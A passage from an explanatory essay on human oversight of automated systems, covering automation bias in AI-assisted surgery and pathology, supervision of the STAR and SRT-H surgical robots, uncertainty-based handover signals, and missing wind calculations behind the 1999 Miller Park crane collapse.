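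As the AI's errors became rarer, surgeons would probably catch a smaller share of its bad cuts and wrongly reject a smaller share of its good ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when errors are rare. It reports a trial in which pathologists read samples with and without an AI's help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Accuracy improved with the AI's help in more readings than it fell. It fell in 32 readings, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

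The pathologists' 12 harmful adoptions out of 120 wrong predictions can't be compared directly with the surgeons' 43 acceptances out of 71, because the figures measure different things. Morais and colleagues counted every wrong line that a surgeon accepted. The pathology figure excludes cases in which the pathologist would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### Still frames, mock lines and no patient

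Surgeons normally choose where to cut while watching a moving scene, not from a still image. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes how recognising anatomy in a gallbladder operation involves following a view that changes as the surgeon pulls on tissue, dissects and moves the camera. *Surgeons versus computer vision* summarises a study of robotic kidney operations in which urologists identified the stage of the operation more accurately from short video clips than from single frames.

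Video would therefore probably raise d′, but perhaps not enough. If video doubled d′ to 0.94 and the surgeons remained as ready to say yes, they would still accept about half of the wrong lines.

The difficulty of the task also makes automation bias hard to identify. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainee surgeons working without AI identified two areas that guide safe gallbladder dissection with accuracies of only 64% and 62%. When a surgeon accepts a wrong line from an AI, we can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether the surgeon deferred to it or would have drawn the same line unaided.

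The mock AI could bias the result in either direction. A real program is likely to fail where blood, smoke or unusual anatomy probably make the surgeon struggle too, so its errors might be harder to catch than invented ones. But a surgeon who had used one program for months might learn where it fails. Whether a machine really produced the advice may matter less. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

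Surgeons would presumably take more care with a real patient. Judging by the laboratory studies of registration, though, more care may not improve accuracy much, and surgeons in a real operation also face time pressure and distraction.

The most serious objection is probably that the surgeon has no chance to probe the tissue. In a real operation, a surgeon who likes the look of a line can still tug at the tissue, view it from the other side or open a few millimetres of membrane, and then reconsider. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised study with recorded video, makes the related point about false alarms that suspicion followed by inspection may be good practice in a real operation. Accepting a bad line on a screen therefore does not mean the patient will be injured, at least while the surgeon holds the instruments.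 A robot that made the cut itself would remove much of the surgeon's chance to reconsider.

A trial in live gallbladder operations could show how surgeons behave when an AI's advice appears over living tissue. According to BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, it planned to enrol 70 participants and collect its main results by the end of June 2026. One of its two AI models marks safe and unsafe zones on a monitor during the operation. Bile duct injuries happen in well under 1% of these operations, so a trial of this size can't show whether the overlays prevent them.

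### Wrong advice in other specialties

Radiologists have done worse than these surgeons under similar conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, close to the share of wrong lines in the gallbladder experiment. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly fell as follows:

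| Radiologists | Fell from | To |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The run of ten correct suggestions probably made the radiologists trust later ones more, and a program that worked well for its first few months in a hospital would have the same effect.

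*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once independently and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall. The rate of automation bias was 7%, counting only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgement.

That 7% doesn't show that pathologists are harder to fool than the surgeons, because it excludes everyone who was already wrong, while the surgeons' 60.6% includes such people. The 7% is closer to a measure of how the AI affected people's judgement, while the 60.6% is closer to how often a wrong proposal gets past the person checking it, which is what a patient would care about.

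Percentages also show how far a pathologist moves towards the AI's estimate, which a yes-or-no verdict can't. If a pathologist's own estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60% and the final answer is 46%, the pathologist has moved three-tenths of the way towards the AI. Aubreville used a statistical model based on this idea and found that the AI's estimate moderately influenced pathologists' answers, and more strongly under time pressure. Time pressure did not make outright reversals more frequent, but it appeared to worsen their effect on performance. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked its output.

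Clinicians can ignore good advice as well as accept bad advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgment and little on an AI. Deference evidently varies with the task and the profession, so the surgeons' 60.6% would be a poor guide to another procedure.

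### Judging first, and other remedies

One remedy is to have the surgeon draw a line for the cut before seeing the program's line. This keeps the surgeon's judgement at least partly independent, and the computer can then show where the two lines differ.

In the earlier example, the program made 50 errors in 1,000 proposals. If the surgeon's own lines are wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the program is wrong, the surgeon will draw a good line in 45 of those 50 cases, and the disagreement will show. The surgeon will also draw a bad line in 95 of the 950 cases where the program was right. The surgeon then has 140 disagreements to examine closely, instead of 1,000 proposals to treat with slight suspicion.

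A surgeon's review of an AI's proposed cut is less useful if the two tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when fat hides a duct from both. Their agreement can then do harm. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes an effect in pathology called false confirmation: when an AI's advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect.

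The closest clinical test of whether doctors should judge before or after seeing an AI's answer was in diagnosis, not surgery. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Everett and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the doctors and the AI together did not prove better than the AI alone. An average improvement doesn't show that the doctors caught more of the AI's mistakes, so the case for judging first still rests largely on the reasoning about independent errors.

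Explanations of the AI's recommendations have helped less. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also covered in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A surgeon who can't see the duct can do little to check a plausible explanation of where it is.

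Hospitals could also train surgeons on deliberately wrong proposals, as *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests for clinicians who use AI in treating sepsis. The paper does not test whether such training has a lasting effect. The training would also let hospitals measure how often each surgeon catches a wrong proposal, though only in simulation, because planting one in a real operation would be unethical.

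A program can instead label the anatomy and leave the cut to the surgeon. *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* (Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues, 2026) tested a real program of this kind for stomach cancer surgery. Twenty surgeons watched a clip from each of four operations and drew an incision line on a still image, then repeated the task with the AI marking the pancreas and nearby vessels. Three experts scored the lines for safety without knowing which had been drawn with AI support.

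The odds of an unsafe line fell to a quarter with the AI (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41). For example, if 40% of the unaided lines had been unsafe, about 14% would have been unsafe with the AI. The odds fell even though the program's outlines were far from exact. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with an expert's outline, they scored 0.66 for the pancreas and 0.28 for one of the main arteries.

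Some of the improvement may come from practice, because every surgeon first drew the line unaided and then saw the same case again. Ishibayashi and colleagues also did not plant wrong labels to test whether surgeons would notice an artery marked in the wrong place. Labels may not suit every surgeon. In the video study of surgical injuries, surgeons with an advanced certificate recognised an injury 70.4% of the time with AI overlays and 84.6% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would be worth checking in a larger group before assuming that the most experienced surgeons benefit from the same display as trainees.

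## Supervising robots that cut and sew soft tissue

When a robot makes the cut or places the stitch itself, the supervisor has to find any mistake in the robot's plan beforehand or stop the tool in time. Both are harder in soft tissue such as bowel, which slides, stretches and swells during an operation, than in bone. According to Children's National's *Robotic system automates soft-tissue surgery*, this unpredictability had limited autonomous surgery to rigid parts of the body.

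Supervisors of two research robots inspect very different things. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) computes a position for every stitch, and an operator approves the positions before sewing starts. The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) chooses its movements as it goes, so its supervisor can judge only a short verbal instruction and the moving tools.

### STAR: approving a row of stitches

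STAR sews two ends of bowel together, an operation called anastomosis. If the stitches are too far apart or too shallow, the join can leak. When its developers tested a version on pigs in 2016, the bowel lay outside the body in a fixed position, and the operator monitored each sub-step. Strickland reported in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that the robot did better than surgeons given the same task, although people occasionally reached in to help. It completed 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment.

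Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, moved the operation inside the abdomen, where the bowel rises and falls with the animal's breathing. The procedure runs like this:

1. A surgeon cuts the bowel, hangs the two ends side by side and puts fluorescent markers on the corners.
2. The software waits for the pause between breaths, scans the tissue in three dimensions and computes two rows of stitches 3 millimetres apart. One row has extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are likely.
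3. The software checks whether the sewing tool would collide with the tissue at any point, and warns the operator if it might.
4. The operator chooses a row and approves it.
5. The robot places one stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the thread tight.
6. The camera looks at the markers again. If any has moved more than 3 millimetres, the software suggests a new plan. A shift of that size is more than half the width of the tool's jaw, so the old positions would no longer be reliable.
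7. If a stitch misses or catches only one of the two layers, the operator shifts the tool slightly and repeats it.

The researchers compared STAR with surgeons on model bowel that moved as if breathing. The surgeons worked once with hand-held keyhole instruments and once with a da Vinci. STAR then performed the operation on four pigs, and a surgeon performed it by hand on one.

| Tissue and method | Joins | Stitches | Corrections per stitch | Average time (minutes) |
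|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bowel, STAR | 5 | 118 | 0.17 | 55 |
| Model bowel, da Vinci | 4 | 139 | 0.44 | 32 |
| Model bowel, by hand | 4 | 111 | 1.03 | 51 |
| Live pigs, STAR | 4 | 86 | 0.34 | 62 |
| Live pig, by hand | 1 | 21 | 0.43 | 26 |

For the surgeons, a correction meant pushing the needle in and immediately pulling it out again.

STAR got 83% of its stitches right at the first attempt on the models, but only 66% in the pigs, where 29 of 86 needed adjusting. The pig figure is probably the better comparison with the 57.8% from 2016. It also comes from a more closely supervised robot, because the researchers had the operator fine-tune the starting position and approve each firing of the needle. Between 17% and 46% of stitches needed correction, depending on the pig. The causes included swollen tissue that didn't fit the jaw and a tool that bent where it passed through the abdominal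 wall. The average adjustment was nearly 4 millimetres, more than the planned gap between stitches.

The operator made 29 corrections, but we can't tell what share of the necessary corrections that was, because nobody counted the stitches that the operator should have corrected but didn't. After a week, the researchers removed the joins and raised the pressure inside them to a maximum of 1.2 pounds per square inch. Two of STAR's joins and the surgeon's reached the maximum, while STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. The one that failed at 0.23 had received the fewest corrections, 4 in 24 stitches. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on leakage. Four pigs and one comparison animal are too few to establish that, but the pressures suggest that a row of stitches can satisfy the operator and still be weak.

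One possible reason is that the operator could not see everything that makes a stitch hold. The robot planned from a three-dimensional scan, but the operator watched a flat picture, which Saeidi and colleagues considered sufficient for supervision. However, the faults on the model bowel included shallow stitches, and a flat picture shows depth poorly. Thread tension was even harder to judge. The robot's force sensor sits outside the body, where it picks up the push of the abdominal wall as well as the pull of the thread. The software can't calculate the force at the tip because there are at least seven unknown forces and torques but only six measurements. The developers plan to put a sensor at the tip, and another to detect whether both layers of bowel are in the jaw before the needle fires. The second sensor would replace a judgement by eye with a measurement, much as the probe does in knee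 surgery.

Supervision also took about 10 of the 62 minutes in the pig surgeries, and planning took another 8 or 9. A hospital that wanted a faster robot would be tempted to cut supervision and planning first.

### SRT-H: short instructions and two seconds of movement

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that carried out part of a gallbladder removal using a learned policy, a control program trained on examples. The robot had to clip the duct and the artery and cut between the clips. To train the policy, the researchers recorded about 17 hours of people doing this with a da Vinci on gallbladders taken from pigs. The recordings include deliberate mistakes, such as a missed grasp, followed by the recovery.

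Every three seconds, a high-level model takes the latest five camera frames and produces an instruction for the next step, a possible correction, and a flag for which of the two to use. The instruction might be "place second clip on left tube" and the correction "move right arm to the right". A low-level model takes whichever is chosen, along with the current camera images, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

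SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not been trained on. Kim and colleagues describe this as fully autonomous, with no human intervention, although people still loaded the clips and changed the tools. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure on average. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that it was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison. The researchers altered the instruments to make the clipping and cutting motions without clipping or cutting anything, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue.

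The 100% success rate comes from only eight operations, so the true failure rate could still be substantial. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). Success is also harder to achieve in a long procedure. If each of the 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, only 84% of whole procedures would succeed. The developers make this general point on their page for *SRT-H* (2025), and it is why they put so much effort into recovery. The robot also performed well when they used red dye to simulate blood, but the gallbladders were outside the body, with no breathing to move them and no real bleeding to control.

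Little evidence from living animals seems to go beyond STAR's. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a recent review, still calls STAR's work on four pigs the most advanced preclinical example. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) examined 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. Models were used in 62% of the studies, and the rest were split evenly between computer simulation and tissue outside the body. The review's selection rules favoured such tests, so it can't show that nobody has gone further. But Colan and colleagues also judge that most of the technology is still preclinical.

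### What "clip the duct" leaves out

Instructions such as "clip the duct" let a surgeon see at once when the steps are out of order, for example if "clip" appears when the robot should be cutting, or "cut" appears before both clips are on. The instructions are also inputs to the model that moves the tools, so they are better evidence than an explanation that a program composes after making its choice.

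The instruction doesn't show which structure in the picture the robot will treat as the duct, where along it the clip will go, or what else will be in the jaws when they close. A video on the developers' page shows the clip applier heading for both tubes at once before the high-level model redirects it to one. The instruction to clip one tube could have been correct throughout. If so, only someone watching the jaws could have known that the low-level model was carrying it out badly.

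The training labels also identify the "left tube" only by its position in the picture, but a surgeon needs to know which anatomical structure it is. If a patient's common bile duct lay on the left, the robot could display "place second clip on left tube", do exactly that, and injure the patient. To prevent this, the surgeon would have to identify the anatomy independently before the robot places the clip.

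A complete path allows checks that a sentence doesn't. STAR's operator can look at all the stitch positions, notice a wide gap at a corner and ask for another plan. Software can test every position for collisions. Afterwards, anyone can compare the result with the plan the operator approved. On the model bowel, the plan called for 3 millimetres between stitches, and the average gap was 3.05 millimetres. Nobody can calculate how far SRT-H strayed from its intended path, because it didn't plan a complete one.

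This advantage is limited. STAR's operator approves a set of points, and that approval doesn't cover how the needle will bend or how hard the thread will pull. The plan also goes out of date whenever the tissue moves, so the camera checks the markers after each stitch. A complete path for a 17-step gallbladder operation would be out of date soon after the first grasp, so a surgeon who approved it would mostly be approving a guess.

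In *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020) had a robot move rings between pegs, a standard training exercise for surgeons. Their software plans the sequence of actions using explicit logical rules, so a supervisor can follow the reason for each one. A separate module identifies failures and explains them to the supervisor. A gallbladder buried in fat is much harder to describe in rules than rings and pegs, which is partly why researchers turned to learned policies.

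SRT-H could perhaps also show the supervisor the movement it is about to make. Its low-level model generates about two seconds of movement at a time, which a display could draw over the camera picture as a faint outline of the tool. The supervisor would have less than two seconds to judge the movement, which is too short to approve it carefully but might be enough to notice a clip applier heading for the wrong tube.

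### When watching comes too late

Suppose a tool moves at 5 millimetres a second and the supervisor needs one second to notice a fault and react. The tool travels 5 millimetres before it begins to stop. If a bile duct lies 2 millimetres from the planned cut, the tool reaches it after 0.4 seconds, too soon for the supervisor to prevent the injury even if they see it happening. The tool would have to move at less than 2 millimetres a second to stay within the margin, and a supervisor who has watched a reliable machine for an hour would probably need more than one second to react.

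STAR's needle is a real example of the same problem. It passes through the bowel in half a second, during a pause in breathing that lasts a little over one second. An operator who needs a second to react can't stop a stitch once the needle has fired. The approval that the researchers required before each firing in the pigs was therefore the last effective human control.

Spoken corrections are too slow to serve as an emergency stop. SRT-H accepts them, and DOTmed gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example. Saying that takes about two seconds, during which an arm moving at 5 millimetres a second would travel 10 millimetres. "A bit" also doesn't specify how far to move. Spoken corrections suit a gripper that is hovering in the wrong place, and a surgeon can give them without taking over the controls. The high-level model has a similar limit, since it reviews the scene only every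 three seconds.

The robot's ability to recover from errors also makes supervision harder. It corrects itself about six times per procedure, so the supervisor repeatedly sees a tool go to the wrong place and has to decide whether to step in. In the eight test operations, waiting was right every time. A surgeon who had watched hundreds of these recoveries would very likely learn to wait, but an error that the robot was not going to correct would look the same for the first second.

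The high-level model was also wrong 5% of the time about whether a correction was needed. If that rate held throughout a five-minute operation, with one decision every three seconds, about 5 of the 100 decisions would be wrong on this point. Most of these errors would probably do no harm, since another decision follows three seconds later. When a correction was needed, the model chose the same one of 18 kinds of movement as the human annotators 70% of the time.

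How serious a mistake is depends mostly on whether it can be undone. A missed grasp delays the operation by a few seconds. A clip around the wrong tube is more serious, but someone can usually notice it before the cut. A cut through the wrong duct can't be undone. Watching is therefore most useful if the robot stops just before the irreversible steps. SRT-H does this when it pauses for a person to swap the clip applier for the cutter. During that pause, a surgeon could check from more than one angle that the clips are on the right structures. The robot pauses only because it can't change its own tools, and engineers should keep the pause if they automate the tool change.

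### Letting the robot ask for help

If people can't watch closely enough, the robot could monitor itself and hand over control when it is likely to fail. STAR does a simple version of this when it requests a new plan after a 3-millimetre shift. Because the trigger is a physical distance, the operator can check the request by looking at the tissue.

Other researchers have based the handover on estimates of how well the robot and the person would each perform. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2019), in *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)*, had the robot cut along a pattern on pig fat while blood hid part of the pattern from its camera. With a clear view, STAR had strayed less from the ideal line than experienced surgeons, according to the University of Maryland's *Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot Raises the Bar on Surgery Precision*. The researchers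 measured how accurately the robot and a human operator each followed the pattern, used the results to build a confidence model for each, and allocated control based on those models. Cutting accuracy improved by 6.4%, and the operator worked for 44% of the time that fully manual cutting required. Kam, Saeidi and colleagues (2021), in *A Confidence-Based Supervised-Autonomous Control Strategy for Robotic Vaginal Cuff Closure*, applied the idea to stitching.

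Modeling the person as well as the robot is sensible because a robot that detects only its own difficulties may hand over to someone who will do worse. Axel Krieger, who led the work, explains in the Fischell Institute's *Tag-team Robot Surgery* that control goes to whichever of them, person or robot, can better perform the next step. But the model of the person is based on measured performance at the controls, and a surgeon who takes over after ten idle minutes may not perform as well as one who has been cutting all along.

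Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested handover on a da Vinci research robot that pulls a piece of meat into a desired shape. A neural network takes the current shape, the target shape and the point where the gripper holds the tissue, and predicts how the gripper should move. The researchers trained five copies of the network on the same simulated examples, each from a different random starting point. The robot follows the average of the five predictions. If copy *i* predicts a movement pᵢ and the average is p̄, their disagreement about position is

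V = (‖p₁ − p̄‖² + … + ‖p₅ − p̄‖²) / 5.

The researchers had the robot request help when V did not fall far enough after its first movement. In attempts that went on to succeed, this disagreement usually fell sharply after that movement. The change in V was much more informative than its size, which was about the same in successful and failed attempts. The researchers also tracked disagreement about rotation in a similar way. When the robot requested help, a person finished the task by remote control.

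Researchers ran 40 trials, half on chicken and half on beef, and deliberately included awkward grips and unfamiliar shapes. The robot would have failed in 21 of the trials without help.

| Signal that triggers the request | Failures caught (of 21) | Failures missed | False alarms (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Either one | 20 | 1 | 9 |

With the position signal, the team of robot and person succeeded in 95% of trials, against 47.5% for the robot alone. Most of that gain came from the person, who took over 23 of the 40 trials. The robot finished 15 successfully by itself. The signal's contribution was to identify most of the tasks the robot could safely keep.

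The position signal still did well, scoring about 2.1 on the discrimination index from the gallbladder experiment, where the surgeons scored 0.47. This comparison is very loose, because the trials mixed tasks that suited the robot with tasks chosen to make it fail, and a realistic mixture would include more borderline cases. With only 21 failures, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

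### The price of a false alarm

Thompson and colleagues treat a false alarm as a possible cause of harm, because it takes a surgeon away from something else. If a false alarm leads to a failure elsewhere with probability q, and all failures are equally bad, the quantity to minimise is

missed failures + q × false alarms.

On the counts above, the position signal scores 2 + 4q and the rule that uses either signal scores 1 + 9q. The either-signal rule, which is more cautious, is better if q is below 0.2, that is, if fewer than one in five needless calls causes a failure elsewhere. q is probably far lower than that for a surgeon standing beside a single patient, but it might not be for one covering several operating theatres. The comparison depends on one missed failure, so it illustrates the method better than it supports either rule.

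A larger share of the requests will be mistaken as the robot improves, as with a supervisor's rejections of a machine's plans. Suppose the robot would fail at 50 of 1,000 tasks and the position signal performs as it did in the trials. The signal would catch about 45 of the failures and raise about 200 false alarms. More than four in five requests would then be unnecessary, and a surgeon might soon start handing control straight back.

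The signals didn't transfer reliably to a new task either. The researchers kept the same thresholds for a two-armed version, in which a person controlled one arm and the network controlled the other. In ten trials, the position signal produced seven requests, only one of which was needed. The rotation signal, which had been the worse of the two in the earlier trials, produced one request, which was needed. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the position threshold would need recalibrating. A hospital would have to recalibrate for every new procedure before relying on the requests, and would need examples of failures to do so.

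### Confident and wrong

The missed failures are the ones that should worry a supervisor most, because the robot carried on without any warning. Disagreement between the five networks can't reveal a mistake that they all share. Suppose each prediction is the correct movement plus a shared error b and an individual error eᵢ. The average then contains b as well, and

pᵢ − p̄ = eᵢ − ē,

where ē is the average individual error. The shared error has dropped out. If the right movement is 4 millimetres and the five networks predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, they agree almost perfectly and are all about 6 millimetres off.

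The five networks are quite likely to make the same errors because they have the same design and were trained on the same examples, all simulations of a box-shaped object. They also receive the same picture of the tissue, from a separate program that removes the surroundings from the image. If that program outlines the wrong piece of tissue, all five networks will work from the wrong shape. And if a person has set the wrong target, the robot may reach it smoothly, with no sign of uncertainty.

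Another gap is that the researchers applied their thresholds after the first movement. That is a good time to hand over control because little has happened yet, but the robot may need a different alarm for a vessel that starts bleeding a minute later.

A request system also changes what the supervisor does between requests. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the robot would run about 755 without a request and fail about 5 of them, or roughly one in 160. A supervisor who watched all 755 would be looking for rare failures in a machine that usually requests help when it needs it, and would find automation bias hard to resist. A supervisor who had learned to respond only to requests would miss all five.

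A check that uses different evidence could fix this, but more copies of the network would not, because they would have the same blind spots. STAR's planned sensor, which would check for two layers of bowel, would detect an empty jaw whatever confidence the planning software reported. In a gallbladder operation, the surgeon could identify the duct before seeing which tube the robot had selected, and the robot could wait for that identification before every cut, including those where it reports no uncertainty.

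## Crane lift plans and two collapses

People drove the cranes in both accidents, in Milwaukee in 1999 and in Alphen aan den Rijn, the Netherlands, in 2015. The accidents are relevant to automated cranes because approving a lift plan takes the same judgement whether a driver or a computer will move the load. A lift supervisor usually has hours or days to check a plan, far longer than a surgeon watching a robot's needle has. In both accidents, the people in charge had that time but went ahead without a calculation that the lift depended on.

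### Reading a lift plan

In the earlier example, a mobile crane has to move a nine-tonne concrete panel from a lorry to an upper floor. The lift plan would include details such as the weight of the slings, the strength of the ground and the wind speed at which work stops. The supervisor compares much of this with the load chart.

A load chart typically has a column for each boom length and a row for each radius, which is the horizontal distance from the crane's centre of rotation to the hook. The hook block and slings count as part of the load, so if they weigh 0.8 tonnes, the load for a 9-tonne object is 9.8 tonnes. Suppose the chart allows 12.5 tonnes over the lorry, at a radius of 14 metres, and 10.3 tonnes over the floor, at 16 metres. The crane then works at 78% of its capacity over the lorry and 95% over the floor. A supervisor who checked only the pick-up point would think the crane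 had plenty of spare capacity for the whole lift.

The chart's figures hold only under its conditions, such as level ground, a particular counterweight and a maximum wind speed. If the crane leans, the 10.3-tonne figure no longer applies.

*Three Iron Workers Die After Heavy-lift Crane Tips Over*, the Milwaukee investigation by NIOSH, the US workplace-safety research agency, explains that lifts above 85 to 90% of rated capacity are called critical lifts because they leave little reserve for unexpected forces. A lift can also be critical because the location is hazardous, the rigging is unusual, the load is unwieldy or irreplaceable, or the crane is lifting people. At 95% of rated capacity, the panel is a critical lift. The University of Washington requires the crane operator to complete a written plan before any critical lift. NIOSH goes further, recommending that a specialist engineer design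 the plan using measured weights and studies of the wind and the ground.

### Checking the ground and the wind

A mobile crane usually lifts with its outriggers extended. These are legs that widen its base, and each one stands on a mat. If one leg puts 60 tonnes on a mat 2 metres square,

pressure = 60,000 kg × 9.81 m/s² / 4 m² ≈ 147,000 pascals, or 147 kPa.

A plan that gives that pressure without a ground test doesn't show that the crane will stay upright. If the ground can safely bear 200 kPa, the mat is big enough. If it can bear only 100 kPa, the crane needs a mat about 2.5 metres square, stiff enough to spread the load to its edges.

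The force of the wind on a load is

F = ½ρv²CA,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the wind speed, A the area facing the wind and C a number that depends on the load's shape. Because the speed is squared, a rise from 9 to 14 metres a second multiplies the force by (14/9)², or about 2.4.

If the panel measures 6 by 3 metres and C is 1.2, the force rises from about 1.0 to 2.5 kilonewtons. The larger force is about the weight of 260 kilograms, a small fraction of the panel's nine tonnes, but if the panel hangs on 30 metres of rope, a steady push of that size moves it about 0.8 metres sideways. If the wind blows away from the crane, the radius grows from 16 to 16.8 metres. Capacity on this chart falls by roughly a tonne per metre, so the crane is over its limit even though the panel's weight matches the plan.

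Some of what the supervisor needs to know is visible on site, but much of it isn't:

| | What a person can see | What someone must measure or calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Its size, damaged slings | Its weight and centre of gravity |
| Ground | Cracks, standing water, a sinking mat | Bearing strength, hidden voids, a slight slope |
| Wind | Flags, a swinging load | Speed at the height of the load, force on the load |
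| Route | People, scaffolding, power lines | Clearance and the largest radius |
| Barge, if there is one | A pronounced list | How much further it will tilt under load |

A supervisor can therefore reject a plan because of something visible, but a site that looks fine is not enough reason to accept it.

### Miller Park: a wind limit that nobody calculated

In 1999, builders were installing the retractable roof of Miller Park, a baseball stadium in Milwaukee, by lifting large sections into place. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries America was responsible for the roof. It rented a crane called Big Blue from Lampson International, which also supplied the key members of the crew. On 14 July, the crane picked up a section with a calculated weight of 913,000 pounds (414 tonnes).

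Allen Watts, Lampson's supervisor, had finished the lift plan at five that morning. With rigging and a counterweight that the crew added later, his total came to 97% of the crane's maximum capacity. About 40 people attended a meeting before the lift. According to the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *Patricia Wischer v. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries America, Inc* (2003), Watts agreed late that morning with Mitsubishi's site manager, Victor Grotlisch, and a representative of the ironworkers' employer that the lift could proceed.

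None of them had a calculation of how the wind would affect the roof section. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Patricia Wischer v. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries America, Inc* (2005), Grotlisch knew that such calculations mattered and had used them for lifts at other sites. He assumed that Lampson had made them but never asked.

The load chart set a wind limit of 20 miles an hour but did not account for wind on the load. A crane expert who testified for the dead workers' families calculated that the limit for this section should have been 11.5. Wind force rises with the square of wind speed, so a 20-mile-an-hour wind pushes three times as hard as one at 11.5. The crane's operator told investigators that the gauge read 17 about five minutes before the collapse. A supervisor comparing that reading with the chart would have found it within the limit, even though the wind force was more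 than double that at the expert's limit.

The gauge was also too low, at about 55 metres above the ground, while the roof section hung at 73 to 91 metres. NIOSH cites later estimates that the steady wind at that height was 19 to 23 miles an hour, with gusts of 31 to 35.

Even the gauge readings are in dispute. According to NIOSH, the operator said the wind never exceeded 20 all day. In *Secretary of Labor v. Lampson International, Ltd* (2002), a case before the US workplace-safety tribunal OSHRC, the judge found that the same operator had told Watts of gusts of 28 to 30 during the final hour. If the judge was right, even the chart's limit gave Watts a reason to stop.

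The weight was uncertain too, because nobody had weighed the section. The crane's load indicator showed 843,000 pounds, 70,000 less than the engineers had calculated. NIOSH blamed the indicator, because the crew had calibrated it with a test weight of only 8% of the crane's capacity when the manual called for at least 50%. The tribunal judge was not convinced, because the indicator had read other, known weights accurately and the engineers' figures might have been wrong. A supervisor can't tell which of two conflicting numbers is right by judgment alone. NIOSH's remedy was to weigh the section with calibrated load cells.

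The slope of the ground would have been almost impossible to judge by eye. The chart allowed a slope of about 2 millimetres per metre. A survey after the accident found 4 to 8 millimetres per metre under the front of the crane, although the collapse may have disturbed the ground. A slope of 8 millimetres per metre moves the tip of a boom about 177 metres high roughly 1.4 metres downhill.

Shortly after 5 p.m., the crane stopped over the place where the section belonged, but the section kept swinging. Watts tried to bring the boom back over the section but mistimed the movement. As the section swung north, the crane tipped over. The section hit a basket hanging from another crane and killed the three ironworkers inside, Jeffrey Wischer, William DeGrave and Jerome Starr.

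NIOSH concluded that the weight, wind, slope and swing together brought the crane down. The companies and families never agreed on the cause. Penn State's *Big Blue Crane Collapse* describes wind on the roof section as the prevailing explanation, while the operator blamed the ground. But witnesses at the trial agreed that the accident would not have happened in a wind of 11.5 miles an hour, so the missing calculation probably mattered even if the wind was only one of several causes.

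### Doubts that did not stop the lift

Watts had more than 20 years of experience with cranes and the authority to stop the lift. He testified that he had worried all day that the wind might bring the crane down and had hoped that Grotlisch would call off the lift. He said he kept quiet because Grotlisch intimidated him and because his own bosses had told him to obey Grotlisch. He had also assured Grotlisch that there were no problems.

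Grotlisch told the tribunal that he was not qualified to supervise the operation of this kind of crane. So the manager was relying on the expert to object, when the expert was waiting for the manager to decide.

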